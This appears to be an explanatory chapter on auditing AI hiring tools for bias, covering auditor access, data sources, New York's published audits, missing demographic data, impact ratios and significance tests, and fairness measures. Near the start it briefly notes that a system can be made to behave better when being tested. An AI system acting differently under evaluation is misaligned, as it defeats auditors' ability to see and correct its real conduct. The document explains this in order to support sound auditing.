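With access to outputs only, often called black-box access, the auditor submits invented applications and sees which ones pass. Pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name won't reveal the failure, because it has nothing to do with names, but an auditor who thinks of changing the university will find it quickly. Cen and Alur regard this level of access as the minimum for any audit. Testing outputs shows what the system does, works with any underlying technology, and can take place before release. They acknowledge that it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. A system can also be made to behave better when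 it is being tested, and sampling its real decisions guards against this.

Logs and data show those real decisions. The auditor can use them to calculate the 0.73 without first guessing the cause, and to see whether someone moved the cut-off or recruiters overrode the ranking. The auditor cannot tell from them why the parser fails.

Documentation includes test reports, policies and records of changes. Here it would show that the parser's vendor measured only overall accuracy and never compared the groups. Documents are also the best evidence of what a company knew and when, but they contain only what someone chose to write down.

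Access to the internals means access to the code, the trained model and possibly the training data. The auditor could run the parser by itself, see it leave the degree field blank, and check whether its training data included foreign universities. This makes it much easier to choose a repair, but it takes time and specialised skill. Cen and Alur argue that full access is often unnecessary, because an audit meant for many systems can't be tailored to the workings of each. They suggest also giving the auditor intermediate information where it helps, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. These probabilities can distinguish an applicant who narrowly passed from one who passed easily, which a yes-or-no output can't do.

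An employer usually needs the vendor's consent to give an auditor the deeper levels of access. The best time to ask is before buying the tool, when the employer can still make that access a condition of the contract.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object that access can expose valuable designs to competitors. An auditor can test a system's outputs without the company handing over any code. For deeper access, the auditor can work on the company's own computers and take no copies. The confidentiality agreement can also be narrow. Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing secrets such as a model's architecture or size, but would generally leave them free to publish criticism, including criticism of how the company behaved during the review.

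In practice, agreements are often broader than that. Lam and colleagues report that most AI audits publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because of clients' confidentiality agreements. Trade secrecy is a weak reason for this, since a competitor can learn almost nothing about how a tool works from an impact ratio. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, as they have in some of New York's published audits.

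The privacy objection is stronger, because the people at risk are the applicants. Logs may contain their names, work histories and ethnic origins, which the applicants did not agree to show to an auditor. The company can replace names with codes and remove the fields that the audit doesn't need. It can also run the auditor's program on its own machines and release only totals. But totals can still expose individuals in small groups. If a published table shows that a group had two applicants and neither passed, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result.

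These precautions leave open how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur suggest treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. If an audit presumes that a tool is lawful, a company benefits from withholding records, because the auditor may then have too little evidence to reject the presumption. Requiring the company to show that the tool is lawful gives it a reason to share its records, because missing records count against it.

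## Getting the data for a bias audit

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs to know what the system decided about each applicant and which group the applicant belongs to. Employers usually have the decisions in their logs. They often don't know the groups, because some applicants decline to state their race or sex and some employers never ask. So even an auditor with full access may have to use incomplete records, other companies' records or invented applicants.

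### Historical, pooled and test data

An employer's own historical data are the best evidence of how it treats applicants, because they reflect its jobs, applicants and cut-off scores. A small employer may have too few records to tell whether a gap between groups is real or due to chance.

Pooled data, which combine the records of several employers that use the same tool, give the auditor a larger sample but can hide a gap at any one company. Suppose a tool passes 50 of an employer's 100 male applicants and 30 of its 100 female applicants, a ratio of 0.6. If the auditor adds records from other employers, where the tool passed half of 1,900 men and half of 1,900 women, the pooled rates are 50% and 49%, and the ratio rises to 0.98. Pooling can also create a gap that exists at no single employer, for instance if men mostly apply to companies that accept nearly everyone.

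Test data are any data that don't come from real use of the tool, such as invented résumés. They let an auditor examine a tool before anyone uses it, or change one detail at a time to find the cause of a gap. They can't show what happened to real applicants, and the result depends on the data set's design.

Under *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* in the Rules of the City of New York, an employer that has already used the tool may rely on pooled data only if it gave the auditor its own records. It may not use test data if its own records are enough for a "statistically significant" audit.

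These limits are loose, because the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no threshold for statistical significance and no requirements for test data. Pooled records may come from different types of job, and an employer's own records don't have to make up any minimum share of the pool. The department also suggests test data to employers that don't collect demographic information. An employer that never asks about race can therefore use the weakest kind of evidence, while one that asks and gets answers must use its real results.

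The law also doesn't restrict the place or period the data comes from. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, of the auditing firm Eticas, report that the population figures in some published audits suggest the data came from outside New York. They would limit audits to hiring records that are relevant to the city and from the past 12 months. That would make audits more relevant and easier to compare, but it would also leave more employers with too few records of their own.

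### What New York's published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit under the city's law that the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They came from three universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules on such tools, but they published their data and code so that others can check the results. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits by eleven audit firms, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection and some companies had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The sample covers only organisations that published an audit, which few employers do.

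Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data had no connection with the tool. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a Python function that picks random numbers from a range. For tools that give scores, New York's impact ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Random scores put about half of any large group above the median, so the ratios are near 1 however biased the tool is. Another audit used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

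Audits based on historical data did not always show which employer's applicants they covered. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results were identical. Gerchick and colleagues think the four reports probably drew on the same underlying analyses, which the city's rules on pooling allow. But a reader of JetBlue's audit can't tell how many of the applicants in it applied to JetBlue.

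Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found that 96% of the ratios in an earlier, smaller set of reports were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and an audit has 20 independent ones, the chance of at least one low ratio is 56%. The 53% is therefore not the share of tools that discriminate, and some of the low ratios may be due to chance. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate below four-fifths of a White group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

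Some auditors also calculated the ratio incorrectly. They should have divided each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, which can never give a ratio above 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because the auditors had divided by a lower rate. This error can hide a low ratio. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio is 0.70 using the highest rate but 0.84 using the second highest.

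In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, and in 62% they couldn't find the type of job. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these newer reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones.

Small groups are also often missing, because an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the exemption because it excludes people the law is meant to protect. However, a group of three applicants can only have a selection rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a reader could learn very little from its ratio. Combining several years of records would help more than abolishing the exemption.

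### How missing data can change a result

Missing data on applicants' race or sex can change the impact ratios, because New York's calculation leaves out applicants whose race or sex is unknown. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far these people could change each ratio. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and that *u* applicants are of unknown group. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, it has *n* + *u* applicants. The number selected is at least *s*, if the tool rejected every unknown applicant, and at most *s* + *u*, if it selected them all. So:

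*s* / (*n* + *u*) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *u*) / (*n* + *u*)

Dividing both ends by the top group's rate gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

For example, a tool selected 90 of the 200 applicants known to belong to a group, a rate of 0.45. The top group's rate is 0.5, so the reported impact ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants are of unknown group. If they all belong to this group and the tool selected none of them, the group's rate falls to its lowest possible value, 90/300 or 0.30, and the ratio is 0.60. If the tool selected all of them, the rate rises to its highest possible value, 190/300 or 0.63, and the ratio is 1.27. This group would then have the highest selection rate, and the former top group's ratio would be 0.5 divided by 0.63, or 0.79. The data are therefore consistent with adverse impact against either group, although the reported ratio is 0.90.

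The bounds rest on the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belongs to one group and got the same result, which can't be true of several groups at once. Gerchick and colleagues say this assumption is unlikely to hold and that the bounds are a demonstration. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. This reduced the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 from 70% to 28%.

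Neither figure estimates how many tools have an adverse impact. The 70% is especially easy to misread, because with very small groups even a few unknown applicants allow almost any ratio. But the milder assumption may be too reassuring. The researchers reviewed earlier work on collecting such data and concluded that applicants who decline to state their race are unlikely to have the same make-up as those who answer.

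An employer can narrow the bounds without collecting more data about applicants by publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this, but New York doesn't require it. Suppose the tool selected 44 of the 100 unknown applicants in the example. The group's ratio is lowest if all 56 rejected applicants belong to it and none of the 44 selected ones do, and highest in the opposite case. The table compares the results, keeping the top group's rate at 0.5.

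| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All belong to the group; their results are unknown | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 40 belong to the group, because it makes up 40% of known applicants; their results are unknown | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Any number may belong to the group; the tool selected 44 of the 100 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

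### Asking applicants

The simplest way to fill the gap is to ask applicants for their race, sex and other characteristics in an optional survey, and to keep the answers away from recruiters. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends this in its *AI in recruitment outcomes report*, which describes its audits of companies that supply AI hiring tools. One supplier sent a survey after candidates had finished its assessment and added the answers to anonymous profiles. It put the profiles of people who didn't answer in a separate data set, which it used to check the tool again.

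Optional questions are now common in the UK. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, part of a later review of employers, reports that most of the employers' hiring tools had an optional question at the end of the process. The employers used the answers to monitor for bias, not to make decisions.

The main drawback is that many people don't answer, and the timing of the survey can make this worse. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and the tool selects 500 from A and 300 from B, a ratio of 0.6. The employer sends the survey after announcing the results, and 80% of successful applicants answer but only 40% of rejected ones do. Among those who answer, the selection rates are 67% for A and 46% for B, so the ratio rises to 0.69. An employer can avoid this distortion by asking before applicants know the outcome.

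Many employers already hold demographic data on the people they hired. The ICO considers this data more accurate than guesses, but warns that using it to test a tool would probably break the rule against reusing personal data for a new purpose. The data also excludes rejected applicants, so an auditor can't calculate selection rates from it.

### Inferring groups from names and addresses

An auditor can instead estimate applicants' groups from information they have already given. First names usually indicate sex. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a widely used American method, estimates race by combining census figures on surnames with figures on neighbourhoods.

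Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. An applicant has that surname, and members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds of A to B are 60 × 1 to 40 × 4, or 60 to 160, so the probability that the applicant belongs to B is 73%. This assumes that, within each group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. Labelling everyone with this surname and neighbourhood as B would misclassify 27% of them, so an auditor can instead count each person as 0.73 of a member of B to keep the uncertainty in the calculation.

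Inferring a person's group from their surname and address is more accurate when groups have distinctive surnames or live in separate areas than when they share both surnames and neighborhoods. Some errors also occur because people take a spouse's surname.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups. If two groups of equal size have selection rates of 50% and 30%, the true ratio is 0.6. If the labelling method assigns 20% of each group to the other, the measured rates are 46% and 34%, and the ratio is 0.74. If it mislabels 35%, the ratio is 0.86, and the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. These figures assume that the errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If the tool itself penalises certain names, labels based on names may exaggerate the gap.

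The ICO found several suppliers inferring gender and ethnicity, often from names. They generally could not show that these inferences were accurate enough to reduce bias effectively. They could estimate only gender, age and ethnicity, and only in broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", so bias against disabled people or smaller ethnic groups would go unnoticed.

The ICO (2024) also objected on legal grounds. Inferred ethnicity is still sensitive data under UK law, but suppliers did not always treat it that way, and candidates often didn't know that anyone had guessed their ethnicity. One supplier let recruiters filter candidates by guessed gender and ethnicity, and did not use the guesses to look for bias. The regulator told suppliers to collect accurate information from candidates instead of guessing it.

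New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is stricter, telling employers that an auditor may not use imputed or inferred data for a bias audit. Some companies have used inferred data anyway. HackerRank (2024), which sells coding tests to employers, published an audit of a program that flags suspected plagiarism. The company used free software to infer race and sex from names, saying this avoided sending its customers' data to another company. The software could not assign a race to 1,053 people.

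The auditor, BABL AI, gave the testing an overall "pass" in July 2024, a year after the department's guidance. BABL AI warned that the inferred labels limited the conclusions and suggested that these labels probably made the records "test data". That reading is hard to reconcile with the guidance, which rules out inferred data and offers test data as an alternative.

The published figures also contradict each other. Including applicants whose sex or race is unknown, the results by sex cover 5,967 applicants and the results by race cover 6,234. The results by sex and race combined include 807 Black men and 807 Black women, a total of 1,614, but the results by race include only 1,070 Black applicants. Anyone can find these errors by adding up the columns, but the published summary doesn't contain the records needed to correct them.

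### Trusted third parties

Alternatively, a separate organisation can hold the sensitive data. Each applicant gets a code and tells that organisation their race and sex. The employer sends the organisation the codes with the tool's decisions, and the organisation returns only the totals for each group. Recruiters never see an individual's answers, and applicants who distrust the employer may be more willing to respond.

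Someone has to pay for this service, and the codes must match across two sets of records. A second organisation also becomes a target for data thieves. Applicants can still refuse to answer, so the auditor should report bounds here too.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can compare men and women under the ordinary rules, but it needs a specific legal ground to compare ethnic groups. The AI Act originally gave such a ground only to providers of high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus extended it to deployers and other providers in a new Article 4a.

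Besides strict necessity, the European Union sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures protect the data and limit their reuse, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
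- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties may apply to outside auditors and trusted third parties, because it is unclear under Article 4a whether a contractor working on the organisation's behalf counts as another party. It is safest for the organisation's staff to run the auditor's program and hand over only the totals, but the auditor then has to trust that the staff used the complete records. An organisation could also seek applicants' explicit consent, which is a separate legal ground, but a regulator may doubt that people who want a job feel free to refuse.

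The deletion rule could interfere with checking a fix, because nobody can measure whether a changed cut-off worked if the employer immediately deletes the ethnic data. A sensible reading is that the employer has not "corrected" the bias until a new test confirms that the change worked. After that, it can keep the totals for comparison, but it will need answers from new applicants for the next audit.

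## Measuring bias and deciding whether it is real

A bias audit requires only simple arithmetic once the auditor knows each applicant's group and the tool's decision. But the result depends on which applicants the auditor counts together, and even a large gap between groups can arise by chance.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses one AI tool to screen applicants for warehouse and finance jobs. In one year, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each kind of job. For the finance jobs, the tool selects 300 Black applicants and 450 white ones.

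### From selection rates to a z-score

In finance, the tool selected 30% of Black applicants and 45% of white applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially worse outcome for one group under a rule or tool that applies to everyone. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to select 360 Black applicants, 60 more than it did.

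The impact ratio doesn't account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, imagine two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67 for women, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would have been 0.67 for men. Small samples can also make fair tools look biased. If a tool gives each of ten men and ten women a 50% chance of selection, one sex will have a ratio below 0.8 in 56% of cases. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule can lead to large errors, both flagging equal treatment and missing unequal treatment.

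Auditors therefore also use a significance test. The two-sample z-test measures how surprising a gap would be if both groups really had the same chance of selection:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups together. For the finance jobs, the calculation takes three steps:

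1. The tool selected 750 of 2,000 applicants, so *p* is 0.375.
2. The lower half of the formula is √(0.375 × 0.625 × 0.002), or 0.0217. This is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, about 2 percentage points.
3. The actual gap is 0.15, and 0.15 ÷ 0.0217 gives a *z* of 6.9.

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone produces a gap that large only about 5% of the time. Chance would produce a *z* of 6.9 a few times in a trillion. Raghavan and Kim's two firms have *z* values of 1.6 and 0.5, so even the larger firm's gap could be due to chance. With the same rates, that firm would need about 145 applicants of each sex to reach 1.96. For very small groups, auditors use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly instead of approximating them.

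A significance test has the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants it detects trivial gaps. If a tool selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, *z* is 4.5, although the impact ratio is 0.98. An audit needs both the ratio, to measure the size of the gap, and the test, to assess whether chance could explain it.

When groups are small, a non-significant result is weak evidence that a tool is unbiased. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect for a given group size. If two groups have 30 applicants each and the tool selects about half of them overall, the gap in selection rates must be at least about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. An auditor who finds a 15-point gap should report that the result is inconclusive, not that the tool passed.

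Impact ratios also make a gap look small when nearly everyone passes. If a tool passes 98% of group A and 92% of group B, the ratio is 0.94, but members of B are four times as likely as members of A to be rejected. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates generally gives a different ratio. For a tool with a high pass rate, an auditor should report both ratios.

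### One tool, two jobs

In the warehouse, the same tool favours Black applicants:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio, Black applicants | Impact ratio, white applicants | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.5 |
| Finance | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 6.9 |
| Both together | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 950 of 2,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

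An auditor who pools the two jobs gets a ratio of 0.95 and a gap that chance could explain. That figure is accurate, but it doesn't show how applicants fared in each job. The chain could publish it without revealing that Black applicants for finance jobs had two-thirds of the white applicants' chance.

White applicants' ratio of 0.83 in the warehouse result is above the four-fifths line, but chance would almost never produce a 10-point gap among 2,000 people. US discrimination law protects white applicants too, so the auditor should report both gaps.

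### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the same kind of masking in real data. They studied pymetrics, a company that had job applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in a role from that of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees.

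The researchers obtained 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under their agreement with pymetrics, the company could not edit or block the research. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had earlier published similar pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

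Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96, and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race. Of the 772 positions in the comparison for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions.

Some of these could be false alarms. An auditor who tests 100 positions without any real gap should expect about five significant results, and staff who repeat a test every week face the same problem. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the positions flagged. It starts from each test's *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is 5% times its rank divided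 by the number of tests. The auditor then flags every position up to the last one whose *p*-value is at or below its limit.

| Rank | *p*-value | Limit with five tests | Flagged without correction | Flagged with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

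After the correction, 82 positions (10.6%) still showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 0.5% of positions for white applicants. The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of their applications.

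Grouping the positions by occupation hid most of these gaps. Black applicants' ratio fell below 0.8 in only one occupational group, architecture and engineering. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to require a separate ratio for each position. New York City's official example of a bias audit appears to merge the records of several employers without separating positions, so an audit that followed it could miss such gaps.

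The study lacks race data for about 60% of applicants. The researchers expect this to make them undercount adverse impact. That must be true of the number of people affected, but the missing answers could move any one position's ratio up or down. The data end in 2022 and come from a single vendor whose games differ a good deal from software that reads résumés. The applicants were also spread around the world, so the study uses the US standard to measure disparities, not to count legal violations. The researchers could not measure how well anyone would have done the job, so they can show that the gaps existed but not whether an employer could have justified them.

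They also found a harm that impact ratios do not measure, since the same people could be rejected by one employer after another even if every position had an impact ratio of 1. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, more than would be expected if the models' decisions were independent. The company kept each person's game results for 330 days, and similar models tended to produce the same decision from them. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

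### The four-fifths rule and the law

The 0.8 rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. Raghavan and Kim explain that the agencies wanted a practical way to choose which employers to investigate. The rule was never the line between legal and illegal. An employer whose test had no adverse impact did not have to do the expensive work of proving that the test predicted job performance.

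The rule's text (EEOC, 2024) makes exceptions in both directions. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold may count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turned the 80% threshold into a mathematical definition of disparate impact, the courts' term for adverse impact, but left out these exceptions and statistical significance. Watkins and colleagues trace how that definition spread into popular software for testing AI systems, where it can be mistaken for a legal test.

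A court uses a longer procedure. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps in the federal statute:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
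3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An impact ratio matters mainly at the first step, and even there courts give more weight to significance tests. Raghavan and Kim cite decisions in which a ratio below 0.8 was not enough because the sample was small, and others in which a ratio above 0.8 did not clear the employer. The supermarket chain's finance results would probably be strong evidence at the first step. The chain could then defend itself by showing that the tool's scores predict who does well in finance.

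These criticisms are correct when the four-fifths rule is used to decide whether a tool is biased, but the rule is still useful for deciding where to investigate. It requires only four numbers, anyone can check it, and it picks out large gaps, which suits a regulator that cannot investigate every employer. The strongest argument against relying on it is that a developer could get a tool to score at least 0.8 by passing some extra applicants at random, without making the tool any better at judging the group it had been rejecting. An auditor can avoid most of these problems by applying the rule to each job separately, adding a significance test, and treating a low ratio as a reason to investigate.

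The guidelines may soon disappear. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional, arguing that they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to take race into account. The office would presume that aptitude tests and similar procedures are related to the job. Former EEOC leaders replied that Supreme Court decisions support enforcing the law on disparate impact as written. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they also criticised the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

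The federal personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) expects little practical effect on private employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would remove an official source for the 0.8 threshold, but it would not change the disparate impact provision that Congress added to the statute in 1991 or the New York City law that requires impact ratios to be published.

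### When measures of fairness conflict

Selection rates do not reflect who was qualified. If 60% of one group and 30% of another could do the job, a tool that selected exactly the qualified people would have an impact ratio of 0.5. Some measures therefore compare the tool's decisions with later outcomes.

Error-rate measures are based on the tool's mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the tool selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it selects. A tool satisfies "equalized odds" if both rates are the same for every group. Calibration requires that people with the same score succeed equally often, whatever their group. For a tool that only accepts or rejects, the closest equivalent is that the same share of selected applicants is qualified in each group.

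These requirements usually conflict when the groups' base rates (the shares of their members who are qualified) differ. In the table below, 60 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 30 of 100 in group B. The last two columns show two ways the tool might treat group B.

| | Group A | Group B with A's error rates | Group B with A's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 | 30 |
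| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 86% | 63% | 86% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% | 28% |

If the tool's error rates are the same for both groups, an employer finds that 86% of the people selected from group A can do the job but only 63% of those selected from group B, and it may start to distrust the tool's recommendations of B's members. If the people selected from each group are equally likely to be able to do the job, an unqualified member of A is three and a half times as likely to be selected as an unqualified member of B. The impact ratio for B is below 0.8 in both cases.

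A short calculation shows why no cleverer tool can avoid this. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *t* its true positive rate, and *v* the share of its selected members who are qualified. The tool selects *b* × *t* of the group correctly. Since these people make up a share *v* of everyone selected, the tool must also select *b* × *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* of the group wrongly. Dividing by the unqualified share, 1 − *b*, gives:

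false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *t* and *v* are the same for two groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one.

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were largely right about the numbers but used different measures. Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score could satisfy both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates.

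*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) uses a version of ProPublica's data in which 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had labeled the same share of reoffenders high-risk in both groups, and those labels had been right equally often, these base rates alone would still make the false positive rate 1.7 times as high for Black defendants. The mathematics doesn't determine which measure matters more. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about false positives, while a judge wants a score to mean the same thing for everyone. The base rates may also be misleading, since recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest.

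In hiring, an auditor can rarely calculate error rates. The supermarket chain can see how its new finance staff perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed, so it doesn't know how many qualified people the tool rejected. Performance ratings may themselves be biased, and a poorly chosen target can build unfairness into a system, as it did in a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. An auditor can calculate selection rates without any of this information, which is the best practical reason to begin with them. The auditor should also report error rates when outcomes are known for nearly everyone, as when a tool flags benefit claims and staff later check every claim, flagged or not.

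### Changing one attribute at a time

A gap in selection rates also doesn't show whether the tool responds to race or sex, or to something else that differs between the groups. Auditors can check for the first possibility with a counterfactual test, in which they change one attribute of an application and run it again. If an application scores 72 under the name Emily and 67 under the name Lakisha, changing the name lowered the score by five points, enough to lose the interview when the cut-off is 70.

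The experiment with 83,000 invented applications similarly varied details such as names on otherwise comparable résumés. Bommasani and colleagues report that it found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. The test is cheaper and better controlled with software, because the auditor can submit the same application twice with only one detail changed.

Barach extends the idea to every decision a tool has made. His method replaces a candidate's protected attributes, and any features the auditor has listed as stand-ins for them, with those of the favoured group. It then measures the change in score and flags the decision if the outcome changes. He tried it on a standard set of US census records, treating a high income as a successful application. Reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed by these attributes, while choosing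 decisions by group membership found 6%.

That would save human reviewers a great deal of time, but the result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Barach defines a harmed person as one whose outcome flips under this same change, so the method is partly tested against its own definition. It also misses any stand-in the auditor didn't list. When Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the impact ratio rose substantially but still fell short of legal parity, because features he had classed as merit, such as education and working hours, were related to the protected attributes.

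A counterfactual test and an impact ratio can therefore give different results without either being wrong. Changing only names would not expose the résumé parser that left group B with a ratio of 0.73. A tool could deduct points for Black applicants' names and still have a ratio of 1 if the Black applicants in that pool were stronger than the other applicants. An auditor who runs only one of the tests will miss one of these failures.

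### Auditing a whole hiring process

New York City's audit examines only the tool, so its selection rates cover one stage of hiring, and small gaps can compound across stages. If a group's impact ratio is 0.9 at each of three stages, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which does not. Gaps at different stages can also offset each other. The EEOC's guidelines start from the whole hiring process for a job, and federal agencies usually don't examine the stages separately if the whole process shows no adverse impact.

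*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed candidates through several stages of selection at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and an analyst there chooses search terms, searches a candidate database run by the vendor TalentClue, and draws up a shortlist. The employer makes the final choice. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

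Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal when she broke them down by type of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
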